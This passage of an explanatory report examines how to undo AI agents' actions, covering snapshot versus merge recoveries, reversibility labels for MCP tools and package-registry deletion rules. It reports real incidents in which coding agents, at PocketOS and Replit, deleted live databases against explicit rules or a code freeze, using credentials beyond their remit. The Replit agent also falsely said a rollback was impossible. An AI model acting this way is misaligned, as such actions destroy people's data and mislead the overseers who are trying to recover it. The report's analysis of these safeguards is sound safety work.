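| Later edit, separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Later edit, same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
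| No saved copy | Agent's edit never runs | Agent's edit never runs | Agent's edit never runs |

In the bottom row, the software could not confirm a copy, so it treated the edit as R4 and held it back. The recovery methods were never used, and those 12 observations are four observations repeated.

As expected, restoring a snapshot erased later work in all four cases, because a snapshot replaces everything. The four files are variants of one made-up text, so the count doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The other two columns are more informative because they show the drawbacks of avoiding the loss. The guarded method never destroyed a colleague's work, but it also never removed the mistake once anyone had touched the file. In a document that people edit daily, it could undo a mistake for at most a day. The merge can undo the mistake until somebody changes the same line, which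 may be much later or never.

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test of agents that modify their own harness (the prompts, settings and tools around the language model). In each of 300 tasks, an agent changed the harness, a legitimate change followed, and the recovery had to remove only the agent's change. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness failed in all 300 tasks. Restoring a snapshot of only the values the agent had changed succeeded in all 300 when the later change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when the later change was within the same structure, such as a new item in the same list.

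Sah and colleagues also had a language model write a recovery program for each change. These programs succeeded in 243 tasks when the later change was elsewhere and in 131 when it was in the same structure. They never succeeded where the narrow snapshot failed, so writing an undo program gained nothing in this test over saving the right values beforehand. The narrow snapshots were about a sixth of the size of the full ones. The advantage of narrow snapshots depends on knowing exactly what the change will affect, which is easier for an agent's own settings than for a command that runs across a company's servers.

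### How a three-way merge removes an old edit

A three-way merge compares three versions of a file, which Git's manual calls the base, the current version and the other version. The manual defines the merge as bringing every change between the base and the other version into the current one. People mostly use it to combine two sets of changes to a common original.

A three-way merge can undo an old edit, as "git revert" does. The base is the file right after the agent's edit, the current version is the file today, and the other version is the copy saved before that edit.

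Suppose an agent wrongly changes a shop's opening time in a three-line notice, and a colleague later updates the contact name.

| Line | Saved copy | After the agent's edit | Today | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens at 9 | Opens at 8 | Opens at 8 | Opens at 9 |
| 2 | Closed on Sundays | Closed on Sundays | Closed on Sundays | Closed on Sundays |
| 3 | Ask for Ana | Ask for Ana | Ask for Ben | Ask for Ben |

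On line 1, today's version matches the agent's, so nobody has changed the line since and the merge can safely restore the saved text. On line 3, the saved copy matches the agent's version, so the agent never changed the line and the merge keeps the colleague's text. The case table in *Three-Way Merge* shows that the method gives a result whenever any two of the three versions agree. For example, if the colleague has already corrected the opening time to 9, the merge leaves it as it is.

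If the colleague had instead changed the opening time to 8:30, line 1 would have three values, 9, 8 and 8:30. As with the limit of 105 in the settings file, these values don't show what the colleague intended, so the merge reports a conflict. Git then writes both alternatives into the file between marker lines for a person to choose between. In practice Git compares runs of lines, so edits to neighbouring lines may also conflict.

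Like a revert, a merge can succeed and still leave the file wrong. If the colleague had left line 1 alone and written "Come early, we now open at 8" on line 3, the merge would restore 9 on line 1 and keep the new sentence, which would then be false. Waghmare and Sufi checked whether the later text was still there but did not test whether it still made sense.

### Commits and database rows

Waghmare and Sufi ran six existing, unmodified MCP tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program that keeps a whole database in one file. They tried 16 scenarios with two sets of test data each, and both sets always gave the same result. A complete repeat of the experiment reproduced every outcome.

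The registry puts the tool that makes a Git commit in R1 and documents a soft reset as the way to undo the commit. According to Git's manual, this kind of reset points the branch at a different commit. The soft version leaves the files on disk untouched. *Doing a soft reset* describes using it to point the branch at the previous commit as "effectively ignoring the last commit". For an ordinary commit with nothing after it, the soft reset restored everything the researchers measured.

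In the next test, a contributor added a commit before the undo ran. The soft reset again went back one commit, but the last commit was now the contributor's, so the undo removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file stayed on disk, so someone could have committed it again.

This differs from a snapshot overwriting later work because the command "go back one commit" identifies its target by position, and a different commit came to hold that position. An operator who runs the documented undo a week late could remove someone else's work, receive no error, and believe that the agent's mistake is gone. A simple guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest one stopped the undo and kept the contributor's commit. The command "git revert" takes the identity of a particular commit, so it would have targeted the right one, although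 it can run into conflicts.

The R1 label also failed in a case with no later work. If the agent's commit completes a merge of two branches, the soft reset restores the branch position and the files but not the records that mark a merge as in progress. A person who commits again without noticing would create an ordinary commit, with no record that the branches had been joined. Whether the undo works therefore depends on the state of the repository before the call.

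The database results vary more. The registry classifies the tool that creates tables as R2, and its undo is to drop the table, which also deletes the contents. This worked on a newly created table, except that SQLite leaves behind an empty bookkeeping table when the new table numbers its rows automatically. But when another writer added a row before the undo, dropping the table erased that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, since neither the table nor the row had existed at the start.

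A third tool, which the registry puts in R4, changes existing rows. It makes each change permanent before it returns, so SQLite's rollback command, which cancels only unfinished changes, could not undo the changes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore saved the old values beforehand and wrote a conditional reverse update. If an agent had wrongly raised a price from 20 to 25, such an update would set it back to 20 only if it was still 25. The method restored the row when nothing else had happened and when another writer had edited a different row. After a later edit to the same row, the condition no longer matched, so the update left the later value in place.

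The condition checks only the current value, so if a manager had looked into the price and deliberately confirmed 25, the update would still reset it to 20. In methods that check and write in separate steps, another change could also occur between the two. The researchers always made the later change before running the undo, so they did not test what happens when a colleague saves a file while an undo is running.

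In these tests, recovery depended more on what the operator had saved and what the undo checked before acting than on the tool's class. An undo that used a saved value and checked a condition could reverse an R4 tool's change after someone had edited another row, while the documented undo for an R1 tool removed the wrong person's commit. The comparison is slightly biased against the labels, because an R4 label covers the worst a tool can do and the researchers supplied the saved values.

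### Two tests for an undo

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that anyone checking an undo should measure both whether it removed the mistaken effect and whether it kept the legitimate changes made since. Their results show why a single comparison with the original state cannot measure both.

| Undo after later work | Matches the original state | Removes the agent's change | Keeps the later work |
|---|---|---|---|
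| Soft reset after a contributor's commit | No | No | No |
| Dropping a table after someone adds a row | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverse update after an edit to another row | No | Yes | Yes |

Dropping the table is the only undo in the table that returns the original state, and it destroys somebody's data. The reverse update does what an operator would want, and a comparison with the original state would count it as a failure. (As with the bank balance, an undo can reliably remove the mistake and keep the later work only if the order of the actions makes no difference.)

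Operators can better test a recovery procedure by making a harmless change between the action and the undo, then checking whether that change survives. Simply comparing the final state with a copy saved before the action can miss lost work. If the action is dropping a table, the undo passes that comparison whether nothing happened in between or a customer's order arrived and was lost. Adding the change takes a few extra lines of code, but someone has to choose it, and a change to a separate paragraph is a much easier test than a change to the same line.

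### Where the labels come from

Most operators won't run such tests for every tool. They are more likely to rely on existing labels, which for MCP tools are the four hints. Waghmare and Sufi mapped these hints to their own classes. Read-only tools are R0, and any other tools that deal with outside entities are R4. The remaining tools are R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't.

Of the 536 tools, 481 had usable hints. The class translated from the hints differed from the registry's label for 118 of these tools (24.5%). It was stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Thirteen of the differences were inevitable, because the registry labels those tools R2 and no combination of hints translates into R2.

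The overall agreement of about 75% makes the hints look better than they are, because 280 of the 363 matches are tools that only read. Of the 178 tools that change something according to the registry, the two sources agree on 83, less than half. For R1, the class that decides the exemption, they agree on 7 of 28 tools. At the default gate, using the hints instead of the registry would change the outcome for 61 tools: 20 would go through instead of being stopped, and 41 would be stopped instead of going through.

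Many tools have no hints to translate. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 servers picked at random from the protocol's official directory and found no hints on 1,626 of their 2,766 tools. Almost every server had hints on all of its tools or none. A tool without hints is classed as R4 under the protocol's cautious defaults, so the gate would require approval even when the tool only reads a file. From a census of 98,291 tools, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) concluded that the presence of hints is weak evidence that anybody chose them.

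This doesn't show that the registry is right where it differs from the hints. Waghmare and Sufi drafted its labels with the help of AI and still describe them as drafts. The only completed review was by Sufi, who looked at 150 tools and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. Sufi gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Of the 31 tools that the registry labels R1, Sufi rated one R1, 15 R2, ten R3 and five R4.

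If those ratings are correct, the exemption for restorable changes covers almost nothing in the registry. The ratings may well be too strict, and the researchers don't treat them as a measure of accuracy. Part of the disagreement arises because people who agree on what a tool does can still make different assumptions about who else might see a change and who could restore it. For example, the registry's labels don't account for a notification sent as a side effect of an edit, but a reviewer who counts it may decide that an outsider has seen the change.

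### What a label can promise before the call

R1 requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state, that a copy of the old state exists, and that the principal has the right to write it back. These conditions have to hold on the day of the undo, so a label assigned before the call is partly a forecast.

The definition doesn't clearly cover later work by colleagues. Suppose an agent edits a team's private file, and a colleague then adds a paragraph. The copy saved before the edit still exists, the agent's account can still restore it, and nobody outside the team has seen the file. If later work doesn't count, the edit is still R1, even though restoring the copy would delete the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi seem to recognise the problem, because their conclusion adds "protection of later work" to the requirements for a convincing claim of reversibility.

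An operator can decide in advance to save the old values, how long to keep them, and whether to use an undo that checks the current state before it writes. With a guard or a merge, they can promise that a late undo is unlikely to overwrite a colleague's edit without warning. But they can't promise that the undo will remove the mistake, because that depends on edits that nobody has made yet. An exemption from approval relies on the mistake being removable, so what the operator can promise isn't enough to justify it.

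A tool's name is also a less reliable guide to whether its action can be undone than it seems. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsent drafts, then reopened them to try to recover the text. In Chromium and Firefox, this recovered unsaved text from a plain text box but not from a formatted-text editor. In Safari, it recovered neither, though they had to control Safari differently, which may partly explain the result. The registry uses a single label, R3, for "close tab" in all of these cases.

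The experiments don't show how many days an R1 label should last. The later edits came without a long wait, and their location determined the outcome. The researchers say they did not test expiring copies or changed permissions, among other things. Their software confirms the copy only before the call, so, like POLAR's check, it would not catch the copy's deletion the next day.

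## The PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and apparently all its recent backups with a single call. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company noticed within minutes but spent a weekend working from an old copy before its hosting provider recovered the newer data. Because PocketOS noticed so quickly, nearly all the harm came from the age of the copy and the time it took to get the data back.

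### The deletion and the weekend after it

On Friday 24 April, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. It ran inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Crane says it did this with a credential that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

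Crane noticed the deletion almost at once. He was watching on his computer, and text messages then started to arrive because systems were going down, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper.

Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion appeared to have removed them too. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Restoring it got the rental firms working again, but without any reservations or customer accounts created since then. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were.

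Crane spent that day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe was also still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

When Crane published the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. The disruption lasted longer than the 30 hours that news reports often give as its length. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

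### Conflicting accounts of the recovery

Crane and Cooper both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two of them making contact on Sunday. Crane also credited Cooper with acting "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with Crane's original post. In that post, Crane describes alerting Cooper on Friday and quotes Cooper's reply that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. The public accounts don't explain what happened between that reply and Sunday.

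The accounts also differ on what happened to the backups. Crane wrote that deleting the volume also deleted the backups. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backup records and made the backups "look unavailable". Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up any backups, but doesn't specify which of these copies Railway used.

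Nobody has published the age of the copy Railway recovered, which matters for judging how complete the recovery was. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, says only that Railway recovered PocketOS's "more recent data". If the copy was from Friday morning, for example, the bookings made between then and the deletion would still have been missing.

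### Why restoring a copy does not return the business to normal

A rental firm needs the database it would have today if the deletion had never happened. A restored backup differs from that database by two groups of records.

Bookings made after the backup but before the deletion existed only in the lost database, so somebody has to rebuild them from other evidence. Bookings made after the deletion exist on paper, in emails or in a temporary system, and somebody has to merge them into the restored copy. If bookings arrive at a steady rate, the sizes of the two groups are:

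- records to rebuild = bookings per hour × age of the backup at the deletion, in hours
- records to merge = bookings per hour × hours between the deletion and the restore

A hypothetical car rental firm receives 5 bookings an hour, day and night, and keeps renting out cars while it waits 48 hours to get its database back.

| Age of the backup (invented) | Records to rebuild | Records to merge |
|---|---|---|
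| 0 hours | 0 | 240 |
| 6 hours | 30 | 240 |
| 1 day | 120 | 240 |
| 90 days | 10,800 | 240 |

The top row assumes the best possible backup, saved just before the deletion, and the firm still has 240 bookings to merge. A newer backup reduces only the number of bookings lost from before the deletion, and a faster restore reduces only the number made between the deletion and the restore.

Rebuilding the bookings is hard because the evidence is incomplete. A payment record shows who paid and how much, but perhaps not which car they reserved or when they meant to collect it. The firm has to find the next morning's customers first. Most of the 10,800 bookings are for rentals that have already ended, and these can wait until someone needs them for the accounts.

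Merging poses a different problem because two accurate records can contradict each other. Suppose the backup shows a car reserved for one customer on Saturday, but during the outage that customer cancelled by phone and a clerk gave the car to somebody else. The restored database would still show the cancelled reservation, so simply adding the new booking would assign the car to both customers. If the database numbers its bookings in order, the restored copy may also continue from the last number in the backup and reissue numbers that other customers already hold.

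PocketOS had to deal with two restores. It first restored the three-month-old backup, and its customers worked in that copy until Railway recovered the newer data. Suppose the invented firm restores its 90-day-old backup after 12 hours and uses it for the remaining 36, while its staff rebuild 500 of the lost bookings from payment records. The hosting company then returns the database as it was just before the deletion. All 10,800 lost bookings are back, but 500 of them now exist in two versions that may differ. The firm also has to merge its 240 new bookings, 60 from paper and 180 from the temporary copy. If it replaced the temporary copy with the recovered database, it would lose those 180, much as restoring a snapshot erased later work in Waghmare and Sufi's file test.

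Some of what was rebuilt over the weekend therefore has to be cleaned up. Rebuilding was still sensible, because customers were standing at the counter and nobody could promise that the data would be recovered.

Dependents keep accumulating until somebody has completed the undo, so an approval rule that compares the undo window only with the detection delay leaves out the repair time. At PocketOS, detection took minutes and the repair took two days, so such a rule would have missed almost all of the relevant time.

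### How snapshots age

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had a similar accident in January 2017 without any AI involved. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, recounts how an engineer trying to rebuild a standby copy of the database deleted the production data instead, and noticed within a second or two. Several of GitLab's backup systems were unusable, so the company restored the data from a six-hour-old snapshot made for its staging environment.

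The engineer noticed the deletion almost immediately, but the snapshot was still six hours behind. When someone notices a deletion at once, the loss depends on the age of the latest usable copy, and if a mistake stays hidden for weeks, the loss also depends on which old copies still exist.

Railway's guide to database backups lists three schedules: daily snapshots kept for six days, weekly ones kept for a month and monthly ones kept for three months. Suppose a customer has switched on all three, and an agent writes wrong prices into a database without deleting anything. The customer needs a snapshot from before the mistake. The last daily one may be up to a day older than the mistake, so it is only certain to last for five days afterwards. The rest of the table is worked out the same way, by subtracting the time between snapshots from the time each one is kept.

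| Somebody notices the mistake | Newest earlier snapshot sure to exist | How much older than the mistake it may be |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 days | Daily | Up to 1 day |
| Within about 23 days | Weekly | Up to 7 days |
| Within about 60 days | Monthly | Up to 30 days |
| After 3 months | None | Not applicable |

(Between 60 days and three months, the answer depends on where in the monthly cycle the mistake happened to fall.)

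A customer who notices after three weeks may thus have to start from a four-week-old snapshot. At 5 bookings an hour, up to 3,360 bookings would be missing from it. In this case, most of them are still in the live database, because the agent changed prices and deleted nothing. The customer can restore the snapshot beside the live database and copy back only the old prices, but somebody still has to decide what to do about bookings made at the wrong price.

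Recovery from snapshots gets worse in steps, and an operator can work out the dates of those steps before the agent acts, which nobody can do for a colleague's later edits. But the dates hold only if nothing removes the snapshots early. In August 2026, the guide still warned that wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, deletes all its backups.

### Why this was never a case for exemption

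No sensible exemption for reversible actions would have covered the PocketOS deletion. Railway's documentation described the call as permanent, so it would have counted as irreversible under both AWS's tiers and Zhai and colleagues' classes. PocketOS hadn't exempted it either. By Crane's account, the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. The incident is evidence about agents that exceed their authority and credentials that allow too much, but it provides very little evidence about how often a properly exempt action later becomes irreversible.

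An operator could also have wrongly exempted the deletion by labeling volume deletions recoverable whenever the volume has daily backups. The backups were inside the volume, so that label would have been wrong from the start because of a mistake about how the storage works, not because anything changed over time. An operator might also exempt deletions in a staging environment, where the data is disposable. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what led to the action. A gate that relied on the same guess would have let the call through.

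The case does illustrate how the work of repair grows the longer an effect stands, and much the same would be true of an action that someone had good reason to exempt. If an agent makes a permitted change to a booking table and nobody notices the error for a month, the firm has the same two sets of records to reconcile.

### When recovery turns out to be possible after all

The best-known precedent is the Replit incident of July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the data was back, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

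At Replit, the data was recoverable all along, although the agent had said that a rollback was impossible. PocketOS's problem was mainly that it could not see the backups, which Railway's staff took two days to produce. In both cases the deletion was more reversible than the people affected had reason to think. This mistaken belief is harmful because people start rebuilding by hand and might overwrite what they needed to recover the data.

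Recovery can also become possible through a route nobody planned, such as GitLab's staging snapshot, or the Stripe records and emails that the rental firms used to recover part of what was lost. A hosting company can also change what an action does. Railway now holds deletions made through its programming interface for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website, and delays the deletion of backups. The call that the agent made in April would now be easy to undo for two days, so the label "irreversible" would have been right for the old version of the call but too strict for the new one. The grace period may not cover wiping, judging by a May forum reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, which offered it only for deleted volumes.

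An operator who has lost data should therefore leave whatever remains untouched and ask the provider for help, even if the documentation rules out recovery. But the hope of such a recovery can't justify an exemption. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong volume through the same call. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A day later, Railway's support bot told mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, that Railway had no snapshots beyond those a customer had set up, which conflicts with the later statement about disaster backups for everyone.

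Perhaps the bot was wrong, or those backups would not have helped with an overwritten volume. Railway may also have made an unusual effort for PocketOS, whose founder's post drew more than 6.8 million views. The thread about the volume deleted on 13 April contains no sign of a recovery. Railway's system marked the thread as solved after a few weeks without replies.

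## Package registries that let the right to delete expire

Package registries, which are public stores of reusable code, limit how long an author can undo a publication, much as Railway's backup schedules limit how long a customer can undo a deletion. They do this because withdrawing code that other programs have come to need can do more harm than leaving it available. When an author asks to delete code, npm and crates.io check how old it is and whether anything depends on it.

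### How a package gathers dependents

A package is a bundle of code that a programmer publishes for others to reuse, and a package registry stores packages for download. npm hosts JavaScript packages, PyPI (the Python Package Index) hosts Python packages, and crates.io hosts Rust packages, which are called crates.

To use a package, a programmer adds its name to a list in their project, along with the versions they will accept. An installer downloads the package, then the packages on that package's own list, and so on. A small package can therefore end up in thousands of projects whose programmers have never heard of it. Nobody needs the author's permission to depend on a package, and the author usually has no complete list of who does.

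Many teams also rebuild their software from scratch several times a day, on a server that may download every package again each time. If an author withdraws one of those packages, a project that built correctly the day before can fail even though nobody has changed its code.

### The removal of left-pad

In early 2016, authors could remove their packages from the npm registry whenever they liked. The programmer Azer Koçulu had a package named "kik", and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. When the two couldn't agree, npm, Inc., which ran the registry, gave the name to Kik. On 22 March, by npm's account, Koçulu withdrew "kik" and 272 other packages without warning their users.

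One of the 272 packages was left-pad, which had 17 lines of code, according to Groseclose, writing for the coding site freeCodeCamp. It adds a chosen character to the left of a piece of text until the text reaches a chosen length, turning "7" into "007", for example. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, the company began to see hundreds of failures a minute as projects requested left-pad, either directly or through other packages.

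Within ten minutes another programmer, Cameron Westland, published a copy that did the same thing, under the same name but as version 1.0.0. Many builds kept failing because widely used programs, including the code translator Babel, relied on a package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3. The registry's rules didn't let anyone publish a version number twice, so the company restored the original 0.0.3 from a backup. It finished at 4:55, two and a half hours after the disruption began.

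Koçulu's removal command worked as intended, and all the damage was in other people's projects. Westland's replacement had identical code and the right name, but it didn't help programs that required a particular version number.

### The npm rule

After the left-pad incident, npm gave authors 24 hours to withdraw a package, after which its support staff checked each request by hand. It later extended the window to 72 hours. In January 2020 it let authors remove some older packages themselves, because removal requests had become one of the most common kinds its support staff received, according to npm (2020).

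The present policy, as npm publishes it, has two parts:

- In the first 72 hours, an author can remove a new package if no other package in the public registry depends on it.
- After 72 hours, an author can remove a package if no other package in the public registry depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads over the last week, and it has a single owner.

This rule would have kept left-pad in place, because line-numbers alone would have blocked the removal.

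Suppose the online shop's coding agent publishes its address function as a public package, "tidy-address", although the shop wanted to keep the code private. The shop is the package's only owner. The table applies npm's rule to the package at three ages, with two possible histories for the last age. The counts are invented.

| Age of the package | Public dependents | Downloads in the last week | Can the shop remove it? |
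|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 350 | Yes, because downloads don't matter yet |
| Just over 3 days | 0 | 900 | No, because it has too many downloads |
| 30 days | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| 30 days | 1 | 60 | No, because another package depends on it |

The early downloads need not come from people, since automated programs also fetch new packages. Once that traffic dies down, the shop regains the right to delete that it lost weeks before. Whether it still has that right at 30 days may depend on whether a stranger's project lists the package as a dependency. A "can be removed" label would have been right at one hour and wrong at three days, and at 30 days its accuracy would depend on luck.

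The download condition also protects private software, though only roughly. A company's private software doesn't appear in the registry as a dependent, but its build server downloads the packages it uses, and those downloads are counted. If a server downloads "tidy-address" ten times a day, that makes 70 downloads a week. Four such companies would make 280, and the shop could still delete the package. A company that keeps its own copy may hardly add to the count, but its builds would also survive the deletion.

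### The rules for crates.io and PyPI

Until 2025, owners who wanted to delete a crate from crates.io had to ask the registry's team, which decided by informal rules. Rust's *crates.io crate deletions*, the proposal that turned those rules into a formal policy, traces them to npm's. Under the policy Bieniek (2025) announced in *crates.io*, an owner can delete a crate within 72 hours of publishing it. After that, they can delete it only if they are its sole owner, no other crate on crates.io depends on it, and its downloads have stayed below a monthly limit.

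During the first 72 hours, crates.io lets an owner delete a crate even if other crates depend on it, whereas npm blocks deletion of a package if even one other package depends on it. Deletions on crates.io can therefore break some builds, but other people can't end the owner's right to delete early by depending on the crate.

The registries also count downloads differently. npm counts only those from the last week, while crates.io compares a crate's total downloads with a monthly limit multiplied by the number of months since publication. The monthly limit was 100 in the original proposal, 500 when Bieniek announced the feature, and 1,000 in an April 2026 copy of the registry's interface description in docs.rs' *docs-mcp 0.1.1*. At 1,000 a month, a three-year-old crate is allowed 36,000 downloads. If it had only 5,000, all from the past week, its owner could delete it just as people start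 to use it, provided no other crate depends on it. npm would not allow this. The owner of a crate with 10,000 downloads in its first month and none since would have to wait until it was more than ten months old, while on npm a single quiet week would be enough.

The third rule never took effect. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed limits on deletion from PyPI, which had none at the time. (A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a formal proposal for a change to Python or its tools.) Owners would have had 72 hours to delete a file, regardless of its dependents or downloads, and after that only PyPI's administrators could have deleted it. Test versions published before a proper release would have stayed deletable at any time. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after people discussing it questioned whether a PEP was the right place to set PyPI's policies.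 Those doubts about procedure don't count against the idea of a time limit.

| | npm | crates.io | PEP 763 for PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Owner can delete if there are no public dependents | Owner can delete | Owner could delete |
| After 72 hours | No public dependents, under 300 downloads in the last week, single owner | No public dependents, under 1,000 downloads per month since publication, single owner | Owner could not delete, except test versions |
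| Status | In force | In force | Withdrawn, never adopted |

The shared figure of 72 hours reflects one company's judgment, and npm itself began with 24 hours. The rules at crates.io were taken from npm, and the crates.io proposal describes the plans for PyPI as inspired by npm too. The shared figure is therefore not evidence that three communities each measured how fast packages gather dependents.

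According to Woodruff and Challande, CRAN, the registry for the statistical language R, allows deletion for 24 hours after a package's first release but for only 60 minutes after a later version. The shorter limit makes sense if packages gain users over time, because a later version can within minutes reach people who already rely on the package, while a brand-new package has no users yet.

### Why PyPI's proposal ignored dependents

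Woodruff and Challande agreed that a rule based on dependents was appealing because it ties the right to delete a package to the disruption the deletion would cause. They rejected it partly because PyPI has no record of which packages depend on which. A Python package may determine its dependencies by running its own code during installation, so PyPI would have to run strangers' code to get the list. On npm and crates.io, the list is plain text that the registry can read.

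They also objected that such a rule lets strangers stop an author from deleting a package by adding a dependency on it, even if they never use it.

Download counts didn't satisfy them either. A specialised scientific package may matter a great deal to its few users, and an old package with few recent downloads may still keep an older system running. A time limit avoids these measurement problems, but after 72 hours it treats a package that nobody has ever used the same way as left-pad.

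At least one of the deletions that prompted the proposal was partly a mistake, unlike Koçulu's. In July 2022, the maintainer of atomicwrites, a package for saving files safely, deleted it from PyPI to remove its official "critical" designation. The maintainer hadn't realised that this would also delete every earlier release. The deletion broke other projects, including the testing tool pytest, before PyPI's administrators restored the package by hand.

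### The "everything" package

A group of programmers accidentally showed how much power npm's rule gives people over strangers. At the end of December 2023, they published an npm package called "everything" as a joke. It depended on every other package in the registry, over 2.5 million of them. *The package that broke npm (accidentally)*, an account by one of the group, describes how they did it. npm allowed at most 800 dependencies per package, so they divided the registry among 3,246 packages, grouped those under five more, and made "everything" depend on the five.

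For each dependency, they entered an asterisk, which matches any version, instead of a version number. npm stops an author from removing a version that another package depends on, and the asterisks matched every version of every package. Authors across the registry who had never heard of the joke could no longer remove their own work.

The group noticed almost at once that publishing "everything" was a mistake, but they couldn't undo it without help, and nobody at npm or its owner, GitHub, replied over the holidays. GitHub responded on 2 January and began removing the packages the next day.

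Some users had already published packages that depended on the whole registry in March 2016, when npm first restricted removals. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) reports that the company deleted them within days, and that they would not have blocked anyone from removing a package because npm didn't regard them as valid dependents. Support staff then judged each removal that came after the first 24 hours, and a person can easily see that a package depending on everything uses nothing. By 2023, software was applying the rule, and it counted every declared dependency as real.

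A count of declared dependents can also be too low, because it misses every private project. Download limits are meant to fill that gap, but machines distort download counts too. Bieniek (2026) reports in *crates.io* that bots, scrapers and mirrors had produced a constant background of downloads even for unpopular crates. The registry now counts only requests from Cargo, Rust's package tool. If the deletion rule uses the new counts, the same limit lets owners delete more crates than before.

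npm could ignore dependents that use an asterisk, as the account of "everything" suggests. This would have kept the joke from blocking deletions, but a careless programmer can write an asterisk for a package they need, and npm would then let its author delete it. The crates.io proposal kept the strict count and accepted that a case like "everything" would need human intervention. That seems the better choice as long as somebody is available to intervene, because a false dependent only keeps an unwanted package online until then, while overlooking a real one can break a working program.

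Getting an up-to-date count of dependents at least takes little computation. Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2026) describes how the registry now keeps a table of each crate's dependents, which its database updates automatically, instead of working out the full list on every request.

### Deleting, deprecating and yanking

An author who can't or shouldn't delete an npm package can deprecate it instead. Deletion, which npm calls unpublishing, removes the package from the registry, so new installations fail. Deprecation leaves the package available but shows the author's warning whenever somebody downloads it. Existing projects keep working, and their programmers can switch to something else when they're ready.

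A warning helps only if someone reads it. Woodruff and Challande recount that in April 2023, the maintainers of codecov, a Python package for reporting test results, deleted it after a long deprecation. Many users ran it on automated build servers, where the warnings had gone into logs that hardly anyone read, and their builds broke. The maintainers then put a new release on PyPI but never restored the old ones, so projects that required a specific old version stayed broken.

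Yanking falls between deletion and deprecation and, unlike either, treats existing dependents differently from future ones. Rust's manual page *cargo-yank(1)* explains that yanking a version deletes no data. Cargo stops choosing that version for new projects, but a project with a lockfile, which records the exact versions it used, can still download it.

Yanking a version can still cause damage. In the manual's example, a crate named "bar" needs version 1.5 of "foo", and the owners of "foo" yank 1.5.0 when the only other version is an incompatible 2.0.0. No new project can then use "bar". The manual advises the owners to publish a compatible 1.5.1 first, much like the small forward fixes programmers make instead of reverting merged code.

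An owner can reverse a yank by running the same command with one added option, but unpublishing from npm is permanent. The author can never reuse that version number, and after removing a whole package must wait 24 hours before publishing anything new under its name. So if an agent publishes the wrong package and then unpublishes it, the second action is harder to reverse than the first, and an approval gate should not allow it merely because it undoes something.

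### Copies that the registry cannot recall

Removing a package from a registry stops new downloads there but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. A programmer who installed "tidy-address" still has it on disk. If they built it into a phone app, it is also on their customers' phones.

Copies also spread without anyone choosing to install the package. An older npm help page, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, describes several thousand mirrors, which are copies of the registry that other people run. Each mirror received new public packages within two or three seconds. When an author removed a package, npm notified the mirrors but could not make them delete it. npm therefore told authors to treat any password in a public package as compromised and replace it immediately.

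The effects of a single publication thus have very different undo windows. For at least three days after publishing "tidy-address", the shop can stop new installations from npm, provided that nobody depends on the package. But it could keep the code secret for perhaps three seconds before outsiders had copies, so publishing fails Waghmare and Sufi's test for a restorable action almost at once. npm's policy doesn't make publication "reversible for 72 hours", because it lets the shop remove the package from the registry but not recall the copies that outsiders already have.

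### Slowing down new dependents

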